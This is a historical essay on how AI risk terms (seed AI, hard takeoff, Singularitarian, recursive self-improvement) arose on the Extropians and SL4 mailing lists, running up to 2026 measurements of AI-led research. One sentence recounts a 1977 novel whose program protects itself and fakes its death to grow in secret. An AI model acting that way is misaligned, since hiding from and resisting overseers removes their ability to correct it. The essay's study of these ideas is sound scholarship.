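# The origins of AI risk vocabulary on the Extropian and singularitarian mailing lists: seed AI, hard takeoff, shock levels, Friendly AI and the paperclip maximizer

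## The mailing lists and the ideas they started from

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will gravely harm people, at worst by causing human extinction. Much of its vocabulary dates from 1998 to 2004, when enthusiasts for future technology wrote to one another on two e-mail lists, Extropians and SL4, and announced longer web documents there. They used *seed AI* for a program that improves its own design, and *hard takeoff* for an abrupt jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. *Shock levels* graded how much future technology a person could take calmly. A *Friendly AI* was one whose goals reliably lead to good outcomes for people, and a *paperclip maximizer* was a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Some of these terms have since spread to academic papers and newspapers, while others were hardly used outside the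 lists.

### The two lists

Extropians was the older list and had a much broader scope. Extropianism is a philosophy of overcoming human limits, including death, through technology. In *The Extropian Principles*, its leading figure, the philosopher Max More (1996), defined "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. According to *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), the movement began with a small magazine in 1988 and added an e-mail list in 1991. AI was one of a dozen subjects discussed on the list. In *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, the list's manager, David McFadzean (1996), reposted the welcome file for new subscribers, which named AI alongside life extension, nanotechnology, space colonization and libertarian politics. The file also asked subscribers not to debate the basics and referred them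 to a reading list instead. Such a rule encourages jargon, because subscribers can assume that everyone else has done the reading.

SL4 grew out of a narrower interest in machines smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an Extropians subscriber, thought such a machine was the best route to every other technology, and he first set up a list for "Singularitarians". Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, gave its opening date as 11 April 1999 and said that each subscription needed approval. He started SL4 in February 2000 and named it after the highest level on his shock level scale. Two years later Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a moderator who kept the discussion on advanced subjects. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,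 was founded in July 2000 to build a seed AI. Goertzel traced the institute's origin to discussions on the Singularitarian list.

### Intelligence explosion, singularity, superintelligence

The mechanism behind most of the later vocabulary comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a passage of 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, Good added, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The argument also needs a premise that the passage leaves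 unstated, namely that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.)

Most people on the lists may well have met that passage through the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993) quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through close links between people and machines, or through biological improvement of the brain. He called this event the *singularity*, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Good's term describes a process, while Vinge's mostly concerns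 the limits of prediction. Vinge connected the two by arguing that greater intelligence would drive progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence, on ever shorter time scales.

*Superintelligence* means intelligence far above the human level. Vinge distinguished two kinds. He used "weak superhumanity" for a humanlike mind that merely runs faster, and strong superhumanity for a different quality of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of experience without reaching one human insight. He thought most speculation relied on the weak kind, though the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

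Later writers did not distinguish between these terms. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms for a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Usage on the Extropians list had been even looser. More's *Principles* defines the Singularity as a time of change so radical and rapid that nobody can foresee life beyond it, and the definition does not mention superhuman minds. Subscribers could have noticed these differences in September 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* brought critics and Vinge together on the list for two weeks.

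In a letter to a programmers' magazine in March 2000, Yudkowsky objected to how people were using the word "singularity". He later reposted the letter to the list (Yudkowsky 2001, *Re: What is the singularity?*). By his account, the word first meant a point where a mathematical function goes to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, where physical models break down. Vinge borrowed the black hole as an image for the breakdown of forecasts. Other people then drew graphs to date the event, and some of the graphs went to infinity. For instance, a curve fitted to world population became infinite in 2029. That had nothing to do with intelligence, but people confused it with Vinge's singularity because it was a mathematical singularity about the future. For Yudkowsky, the word properly meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting failure of prediction.

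### "Singularitarian"

A Singularitarian was originally someone who expected a singularity. The usual account credits the word to Mark Plus, an Extropian, in 1991. The attribution to Plus has good support from Yudkowsky, who changed the word's meaning and had no reason to give the credit away. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) called Plus "the original inventor" and said that he had taken over the term with Plus's permission. The glossary of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, has a later remark by Yudkowsky to the same effect.

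The 1991 date is less certain. The December 2001 version of More's lexicon of Extropian coinages does not include "singularitarian", which More (2001) mentioned as an obvious term he had not yet added. The lexicon does credit Plus with coining "evoluture" in June 1991. Plus was therefore inventing words that year, which makes the date plausible but does not establish it.

Yudkowsky (2000) redefined the term in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He quoted the earlier definition, said that it was not his, and required action instead of belief. A Singularitarian now had to think it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and had to work to that end. He counted helping when a chance arose as 25% commitment, looking for chances as 50%, and full-scale planning as 80%. Two further conditions excluded people he did not want. The Singularity had to be a natural event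 brought about by technology, with no mysticism in the engineering. It also had to be for everybody, so a person who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify.

In the document, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible, because somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and an intelligence could at least have a conscience. He opposed bans on dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short planetwide war. He even said that creating a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal worth sharing. Safety is not the document's main theme, and these passages count against reading "Singularitarian" as an early word for "AI safety advocate".

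The activist sense of "Singularitarian" did not last. Ray Kurzweil titled a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" and used the word for his own vision of the future. According to the Alignment Forum glossary, other writers apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity, which is roughly the sense Plus had given it.

### How to date a first use

To date a term, a historian finds the oldest surviving text that has a trustworthy date and uses the term in the right sense. This *earliest located use* shows that the term existed by that date, but not who coined it, because the writer may have picked it up in conversation, in private mail or from a web page that has since vanished.

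Even devotees' memories of where "singularity" came from are unreliable. In December 1996 a subscriber who signed himself Twirlip of Greymist (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, agreed with Yudkowsky that Vinge had probably not introduced the word in a novel, and that the postscript to one of his early stories was a better candidate. More's lexicon gives "Vernor Vinge, 1986". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which works from page images and invites readers to send in older examples, dates Vinge's use of it to January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind rather than superhuman minds, so whether von Neumann counts as first depends on which sense of the word is meant.

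The evidence for the Extropians list is an archive of about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, according to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announces a searchable edition. Wei Dai, one of the original participants, hosts another copy. The successor list, extropy-chat, brings the total to 256,000 messages, though one former subscriber estimated the gap between the older mirror and the newer archive at about a year and a half. SL4 had its own web archive, which readers copied in 2011, when the list's future was in doubt.

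Reports conflict on how far back the public Extropians messages go. Luke Muehlhauser, who collected and reposted them in 2012, wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private, but Wei Dai mirrored the files and found posts from 1996 and 1997. Messages from the summer of 1996 largely clear this up. Tim Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that under the old rule nobody could forward a post without its author's permission, so publishing the early years would have meant asking "a ton of people". More (1996) replied in *Re: History/archive of list* that the list had always been private "but now it's not". Another message he sent that day, *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (More, 1996), dated the new public archive to a couple of weeks earlier.

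The private period therefore ended in July 1996. By October the welcome file included a warning to subscribers that their posts would appear in a public archive. A search that starts in 1998 misses about a year and a half of public discussion. This includes a July 1997 thread in which someone compiling a glossary asked for terms, and Anders Sandberg (1997) offered "autopotent", "exoselves" and "now shock" in *Re: REQUEST: Singularity Glossary*.

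Messages from before July 1996 are private but not lost. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, said he had practically all of them and believed at least a couple of other people did too. Hanson had proposed in August 1996 that a volunteer gather the old messages and run a program to delete everything by people who withheld permission. In 2012, Muehlhauser still thought it would be nearly impossible to get the necessary permissions. The oldest public message containing a term is therefore weak evidence of its origin if the term could have arisen between 1991 and mid-1996.

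Dates also need care because mirrors stamp the same message in different time zones, so a late-evening post can fall on two different days. Replies provide a check because they often quote the time of the message they answer. More's reply puts Freeman's message at 5:36 a.m. Pacific time, which matches the archive's 6:36 Mountain time. Web documents are harder to date because their authors revised them in place. The extended edition of *The Singularitarian Principles* is dated 1 January 2000 but also gives a revision date of 19 April 2001. Without an older copy, its wording, including its mentions of Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute, can be reliably dated only to April 2001.

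### "Whose fault are the infinities?"

In *Whose fault are the infinities?*, posted to the Extropians list on 21 December 1999, Yudkowsky granted that Vinge and Good had already described the positive feedback of intelligence on intelligence. He asked whether he had been the first to suggest that the function might actually go to infinity.

Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, and the speed grows without limit as the end of the fourth year approaches. Under ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling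 every two calendar years, the speed would always remain finite. No physical machine could follow the curve to its end, and Yudkowsky later called the speculation half-serious. Ken Clements (1999), in *Re: Whose fault are the infinities?*, objected the same day that the number of instructions per second a given sum of money will buy doubles, while the speed of a given computer never changes. On that view, the AIs would have to keep acquiring new hardware to stay on schedule.

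As evidence for his claim, Yudkowsky offered an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, whose first version he dated to early 1996. The public archive begins some months later, so we cannot tell from it whether someone on the list had the idea earlier. The December 1996 message by Twirlip of Greymist does contain the premise, "Computers double in power every two subjective years", where subjective years are years as the AI experiences them. But the premise appears in a quotation within a quotation, and the marks alone do not reveal who wrote it. In any case, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of induction, had published an argument of this kind in 1985, ending in an "infinity point". By the time of the March 2000 letter, Yudkowsky was attributing the speculation to "some, including myself".

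### Ideas older than their names

Muehlhauser's interest in the archive was part of a larger project. In 2012 he compiled what he called an incomplete timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. The timeline ends in 1993 and already includes most of the ideas behind the lists' vocabulary.

Samuel Butler worried in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant agents on the planet, and he recommended giving machines up. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm do so by interfering with every part of human life and lobotomizing those who resist. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before he named it, and in 1970 he considered a machine that pursues a pointless goal. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that people can predict little about what follows machine superintelligence,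 an idea close to Vernor Vinge's singularity, though Lukasiewicz didn't use the word. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program improves its own intelligence, seeks resources, protects itself, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

Muehlhauser's categories call for some caution because he sorted the old texts under new headings. He filed Ryan's plot under "convergent instrumental goals" and "the treacherous turn", phrases from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work of the 2010s, but depicting a machine that grabs resources in a novel is different from arguing that almost any machine would. This does not undermine his main conclusion that the ideas changed as they passed from person to person over decades, rather than appearing all at once in the minds of a few great men. He also credited the Extropians list with many new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky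 and Goertzel later developed in public. He left the years after 1993 for another time.

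## Seed AI: a program that improves its own design

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list about *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), a web document on how to build an AI that would improve itself until it far surpassed people. It had four alternative titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs" and "Applied Theology 101". The document was about half finished, at 210 kilobytes, but he released it early so that people could use it in Hanson's colloquium on Vinge.

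His announcement is the earliest use of "seed AI" found so far, though a fuller search of the archive might turn up an older one. The term must be slightly older than the message, because the table of contents already has a section called "Seed AIs". An entry on the community site LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with coining it. In the announcement, he thanked Max More for prompting the document but nobody for the term, which is consistent with his having coined it but doesn't prove it.

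A comment by More in the colloquium had prompted it. He was sure that human-level AI would arrive eventually, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent machines. He noted that most people found the first step harder to believe than the second. Yudkowsky thought More's objection was the best anyone had raised. He tried to list the properties of a self-improving program that would settle the question, and at about three in the morning he realized that they needed a page of their own.

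### How the design would work

Yudkowsky summarized the design in a companion page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998). He also posted the main passages to the list in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), an hour after the announcement.

The programmers would begin by writing modules for particular kinds of material, which he called "domdules" (domain modules). They would add a world-model to join the modules together, and machinery for symbols, memory, goals and self-awareness. His precedent for a module was David Marr's computer model of vision, which gets from a flat image to solid objects by extracting progressively higher-level features. For self-improvement, the most important module would deal with program code. People have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so they write programs without directly perceiving what the code is doing. A seed AI would perceive code directly while writing and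 running it.

Emlyn O'Regan, a subscriber, asked whether the AI would live in a simulated space. In *Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that code was already a richer environment than any people had seen. O'Regan also asked whether Yudkowsky had started building the AI, but he was still working on the prerequisites, chiefly the supply of powerful hardware and a new programming language.

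Self-improvement depends on three quantities. *Power* is the computing power available to the AI. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. *Intelligence* raises efficiency, because a more intelligent AI finds better ways to write its own code. Yudkowsky supposed that the first crude version would need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it rewrote itself until it was as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of the hardware. It could use the other 99% to think better, and might then find savings it had missed. All of this could happen on the same computer. More power would matter later, once the AI could improve circuit design or manufacturing.

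Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement would hit a bottleneck and then make a "sharp snap upwards", starting below human intelligence and quickly passing it. In his account, an AI that does not understand its own architecture can make its existing parts run faster but cannot invent new ones. Once it understands the architecture, it can design new abilities or a better AI.

Yudkowsky had a separate argument for why an AI would not stay at the human level. He imagined combining the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. This combined player could wonder how to get a queen to some square, blink, and have a million moves examined. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with every human ability would likewise have a computer's speed and precision, so it would be well past human-equivalent from the start.

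Yudkowsky took More's doubt seriously and added an argument for it. Nearly all people have about the same intelligence, which might mean that any mind tends to get stuck at that level. He answered that people do not wire their own brains. Genes produce the process that does, and that process is far less intelligent than the person who results, so we can infer little from the human level about where a self-rewriting mind would stop. He conceded that More could still be right, because a seed AI with the wrong combination of power and efficiency might stay at the human level for years, though he guessed ten at most.

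Jeff Davis raised another objection in August 1999, in the thread *IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*. He argued that the final version would have to run on the same hardware that was just enough for the first, so turning wasteful code into nearly perfect code might bring a big gain but not an unlimited one. Yudkowsky replied that the first version would be so inefficient that its hardware should easily be enough for superhuman intelligence. His reply accepts a limit above the human level. It was enough to answer More, but it relied on a guess about how wasteful the early code would be.

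### From 1998 to the three stages

Yudkowsky's definitions of "seed AI" set different requirements. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described an AI "initially dumber than human" that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it surpasses people. *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (May 2000) announced a new version of the document as a guide to building a "self-improving or 'seed' AI". In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, Yudkowsky told readers of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, that the term meant an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. This definition is much weaker than the 1999 one, since a program could rewrite its own code for years without becoming much more intelligent.

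*The Plan to Singularity* called for an open-source project and an industry of AI programming tools, with a seed AI built by 2010 and preferably by 2005. In a note added after the founding of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky called much of this plan obsolete. He now thought a private research team could build a seed AI in three stages.

He described the stages on SL4 on 5 August 2001, in *Milestones for GISAI* (2001). (GISAI stood for *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the document's new title.)

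1. **Reaching general intelligence.** The programmers build the machinery of thought, and the AI's changes to itself are unintelligent. Simple rules that improve other rules run in the background.
2. **Intelligent self-modification.** The AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design. It rewrites itself from the programmers' language into machine code of its own.
3. **Raising skills to the human level.** The work now looks more like teaching than programming. People teach the AI, especially about design, or it acquires more hardware, until the Singularity.

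In his first stage, the programmers would begin by getting all the parts to produce one "choreographed" thought, which they would plan in advance but general machinery would carry out. They might then write a concept of "three billiard balls" by hand, followed by "three" and "number". Later they would delete "three" and see whether the AI could form the concept by itself. He guessed that an AI about halfway through these milestones could learn tic-tac-toe.

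The order of the stages matters because the AI starts redesigning itself before its skills reach the human level. Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" only for a later climb that carries the AI well past human intelligence without much further human input. He wanted the work on Friendliness finished before the takeoff began, but he did not know when that would be. He thought he knew how to build several things that would be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know whether all of them were necessary, so it might come during the first or second stage.

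### When the gains add up

Whether a seed AI levels off or keeps improving depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to its capability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is 10 × (1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*), or 10*n* if *r* is exactly 1. When *r* is below 1, the total gain never exceeds 10/(1 − *r*).

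| *r* | Gain after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 500.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159.4 | 11,639 | none |

With *r* = 0.9 the AI at best doubles its original capability, while with *r* = 1.1 it has more than a hundred times that capability after 50 rounds. After three rounds, however, the two cases differ by only 6% of the original capability, so early success at self-improvement is poor evidence of what will happen later.

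Yudkowsky described the same threshold in words in 1998. He called it the "Transcend Point", where each gain in intelligence produces a gain in efficiency that produces at least as much intelligence again. He expected a series of snaps and bottlenecks, with *r* falling close to zero at each bottleneck, rather than the constant *r* used in the table. John von Neumann had earlier written of a similar threshold for machines that build other machines. Below a critical size, their products get worse, while above it each machine can build something more complex than itself.

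Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, give a case where *r* is low. A compiler can process its own source code and so make itself faster. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggested that the first pass might yield 20%, the second 3%, and further passes soon nothing. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, the total would never get much past 24%. The compiler gets faster each time but no better at finding improvements, because it keeps applying the same methods. (Yudkowsky's 1998 table of contents had a section on "self-swallowing compilers".)

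The table counts rounds, and a round might take a minute or a year. If each round needed a new factory, an AI with *r* above 1 could still take years to progress.

### Turing's child machine and Eurisko

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing an adult mind directly. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so, as *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) recounts, sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to write an intelligent program. He expected educating the child program to take about as much effort as educating a human child, which Hall estimates would be less than 1% of the work. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages.

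Like Turing's child machine, a seed AI starts small and grows beyond what its programmers wrote, but it is also supposed to rewrite the mechanism it learns with. Turing's proposal doesn't require this of the child, which learns from a teacher. If the child's learning mechanism has a limit, more lessons will not remove it.

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to one another to produce better ones. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI, and pointed to its results in game-playing and chip design. He also thought it had stopped improving where his theory predicted it would. Eurisko could not program itself to handle new domains, so it could improve its rules but not its architecture.

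Hall describes the outcome less hopefully. Eurisko and its predecessor, AM, came closest to the kind of learning that AI researchers wanted, but both "ran out of steam" after a promising start. So did every other attempt at a program that would keep improving itself, and researchers eventually called the hope of building one the "bootstrap fallacy". Both readings fit the facts, because a single stalled program could not show whether the next one needed to understand its own architecture, as Yudkowsky thought, or would stall at some other point anyway, as the sceptics' view implied.

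### Hanson's objection

Hanson questioned the evidence for expecting any sudden jump. He pointed out that people had long improved themselves in many ways, mostly by accumulating small improvements. Yudkowsky replied that he was explaining how he thought the AI he had designed would work, not arguing by analogy with other kinds of growth. In human evolution, he argued, one thing optimizes another, while a seed AI optimizes itself. He saw no precedent for that in nature.

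Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* on 10 September 1998 that Yudkowsky was using an analogy after all, with the history of AI. Yudkowsky had described that history as a few big wins in a wasteland of failures and expected a seed AI to advance in the same way. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on a page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good as the best AI programmers. But the skill, he argued, took years of reading and experience. He thought even Eurisko counted against Yudkowsky, because Lenat had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Lenat had gone on to Cyc, a project to collect a vast number of small pieces of knowledge.

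Hanson also disputed that self-enhancement was new, since a culture can change itself by choosing to change what adults teach children. He argued that the sharp transitions in human history were changes in the *rate* of growth. The first modern humans in Europe may have been a breakthrough, but their numbers did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. By analogy, AI might well make growth faster, but that is far from "AI gods in a few weeks".

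The next day Yudkowsky (1998), replying in *Singularity*, argued that people could only debate the matter rationally by examining a specific AI design, and that setting one analogy against another was "basically unresolvable". On 17 September Hanson (1998), again in *Singularity*, listed processes including the growth of the biosphere, the world economy, cities, science, computer hardware and AI research, and asked which of them Yudkowsky accepted as relevant. If none was, Hanson asked whether he could state his theory concisely, where it came from and what evidence could support it.

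Hanson's last question was the hardest to answer because nobody had built the design, so nobody could test claims about how it would behave. Yudkowsky himself had presented *Singularity Analysis* as a series of educated guesses. The design shows how each improvement could make the next one easier, but it gives no reason to think that *r* is 1.1 rather than 0.9. Hanson's analogies could not settle this either. Cultures do improve themselves, but they depend on brains they cannot redesign, so their slow growth does not show that a mind able to redesign itself would also grow slowly. The two men were still debating years later, and their published debate includes a chapter by Yudkowsky called "The Weak Inside View", his name for cautious prediction from a process's inner workings.

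### "Recursive self-improvement" takes over

Yudkowsky wrote of "self-enhancing" intelligences in 1998 and of "self-improving" ones by 2000. Academic writers mostly adopted "self-improving". Hall traced the subject to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, often called the start of AI as a field. The proposal listed self-improvement as one of seven topics. Hall's paper does not use "seed AI" in its title or keywords.

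Hall asked whether a program that reaches a certain level of ability, which he called "universality", can then improve itself without limit. Three arguments suggested that no such level exists. Animals learn, but no chimpanzee will ever build even a chimp-level AI. Every self-improving program up to then had stalled. And a learning system works quickly only if it is biased towards some kinds of answer, which restricts what it can learn. An argument for universality was that evolution also builds complex things by searching, and it did not stop at single-celled life.

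The example of the scientific community persuaded Hall that open-ended self-improvement is possible. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifetimes, but science as a whole has improved exponentially and shows no sign of an upper bound. If people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can build a community of such machines, and that community could improve itself without limit. The argument gives some reason to believe in open-ended improvement but none to believe in a sudden jump, since scientific progress has been gradual. On that point it is closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's.

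The title of Yampolskiy's paper refers to both seed AI and recursive self-improvement, but the text mainly uses "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. Yampolskiy distinguished RSI from two simpler kinds of program behavior. Some computer viruses modify their own code to avoid detection without getting any better. Other programs improve by tuning their settings for a task, but soon run into diminishing returns. A recursively self-improving system must also improve its ability to improve itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working system that met the definition.

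He also saw a problem with the word "self". If a program replaces most of its code in every generation, it is unclear what stays the same, and it may be more accurate to say that the program builds a different, better one. He separated direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes, from indirect forms, such as AI programs and human scientists working as a team. He noted that human programmers were already using better and better software to write AI, but said this was not really self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves remained unenhanced.

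"Seed AI" gradually began to sound dated. An editor marked the LessWrong entry on the term for updating because it still described the Singularity Institute as trying to build a seed AI. "Recursive self-improvement" may have lasted better because it refers to a process rather than one kind of program, so people could keep using it when AI developed differently from the 1998 design.

### Recursive self-improvement in 2026

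Yudkowsky imagined a single program, running mostly on one set of hardware, that reads and edits its own source code. In 2026 the self-improvement under discussion happens inside companies, where AI models write code, run experiments and help train the next model, while people choose the goals and check the results. Much of a model's ability comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from code that someone wrote, and the model usually contributes to a successor instead of editing itself. This is much closer to Yampolskiy's indirect form than to a seed AI.

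In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It said that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The word "successor" avoids Yampolskiy's puzzle about the self. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), only computing power would limit the pace in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement. In the 1998 design, by contrast, the first big gains came from using a fixed amount of computing power better.

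In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

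Claude's share of the work is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But people also use AI in the work they lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. Most of AI's part in the speedup came from helping researchers, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important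 parts of training by itself. Outsiders cannot fully check these numbers, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

An exact figure for the speedup would not be enough to find the value of *r*. That also requires knowing whether faster research leads to an equal or larger speedup in the next round. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR research note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham from July 2026, discusses whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. More and Hanson raised essentially the same question in 1998, but researchers now have some data to help answer it.

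By then the subject had also reached the general press. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, described companies raising hundreds of millions to build software that optimizes itself ("foom" is slang for an abrupt takeoff). In November Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the day after METR published its estimate. He later said that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

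When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, noted that it uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The bill instead prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. The sponsors had said that existing models could automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the ban would cover models already in use. Under Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, a ban on it would not yet cover anything.

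The bill also removes the distinction between human-level AI and superintelligence with which the 1998 argument began. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. More and Yudkowsky considered such a machine only human-level AI, and they disagreed about whether it would soon lead to anything more capable.

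## Hard takeoff and soft takeoff

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff is more abrupt than a soft one, but writers have meant different things by "abrupt". Some mean that the change is quick, and others that it needs no human help, comes without warning, happens inside a single project, or happens before AI has much effect on the economy. The earliest surviving uses of the terms date from September 1998, in the debate on Vinge's singularity that Hanson ran on the Extropians list.

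### The debate of September 1998

Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson, to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen sent comments, though none of those three did, and Vinge replied in writing. From 6 to 20 September, anyone on the list could join the discussion.

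The commentators had no common word for the speed of the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "verticality" and wanted to distinguish it from two other claims, that superintelligence will arrive and that nobody can predict what follows. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects would be gradual because it would need money and the cooperation of slower people, companies and machines. Yudkowsky divided the singularity into two stages. In the "Horizon", the first enhanced minds make history more complicated, perhaps for a generation. In the "Transcend", an AI rewrites itself over and over, perhaps in a fraction of a second. He already wrote that the feedback cycle "takes off" at this stage, but he did not use "hard" or "soft".

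Vinge argued that superintelligence might plausibly produce, as a side effect, a speedup that looks vertical to a human observer, because people were building devices that could run simulations faster than a brain can.

After Vinge softened "unknowable" to "qualitatively less understandable", Hanson thought the central issue was timing. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that it had hardly accelerated over a century in which computers became enormously faster. Hal Finney, another subscriber, answered that the world's computers together might still be too weak compared with its brains to have a noticeable effect. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy, current trends suggested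 a doubling every two years or so, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

They did not resolve the question. In a statement for the list on 16 September, Vinge reduced the singularity to two claims, neither of them about speed: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and progress after that would be harder to understand than past progress. Hanson gave up the same day. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion. He now concluded that it did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed, which meant that anyone who wanted to argue about speed would need another word.

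### Who used "takeoff" first

The oldest texts found so far suggest that Vinge coined "hard takeoff", though Yudkowsky did more than anyone to popularize it.

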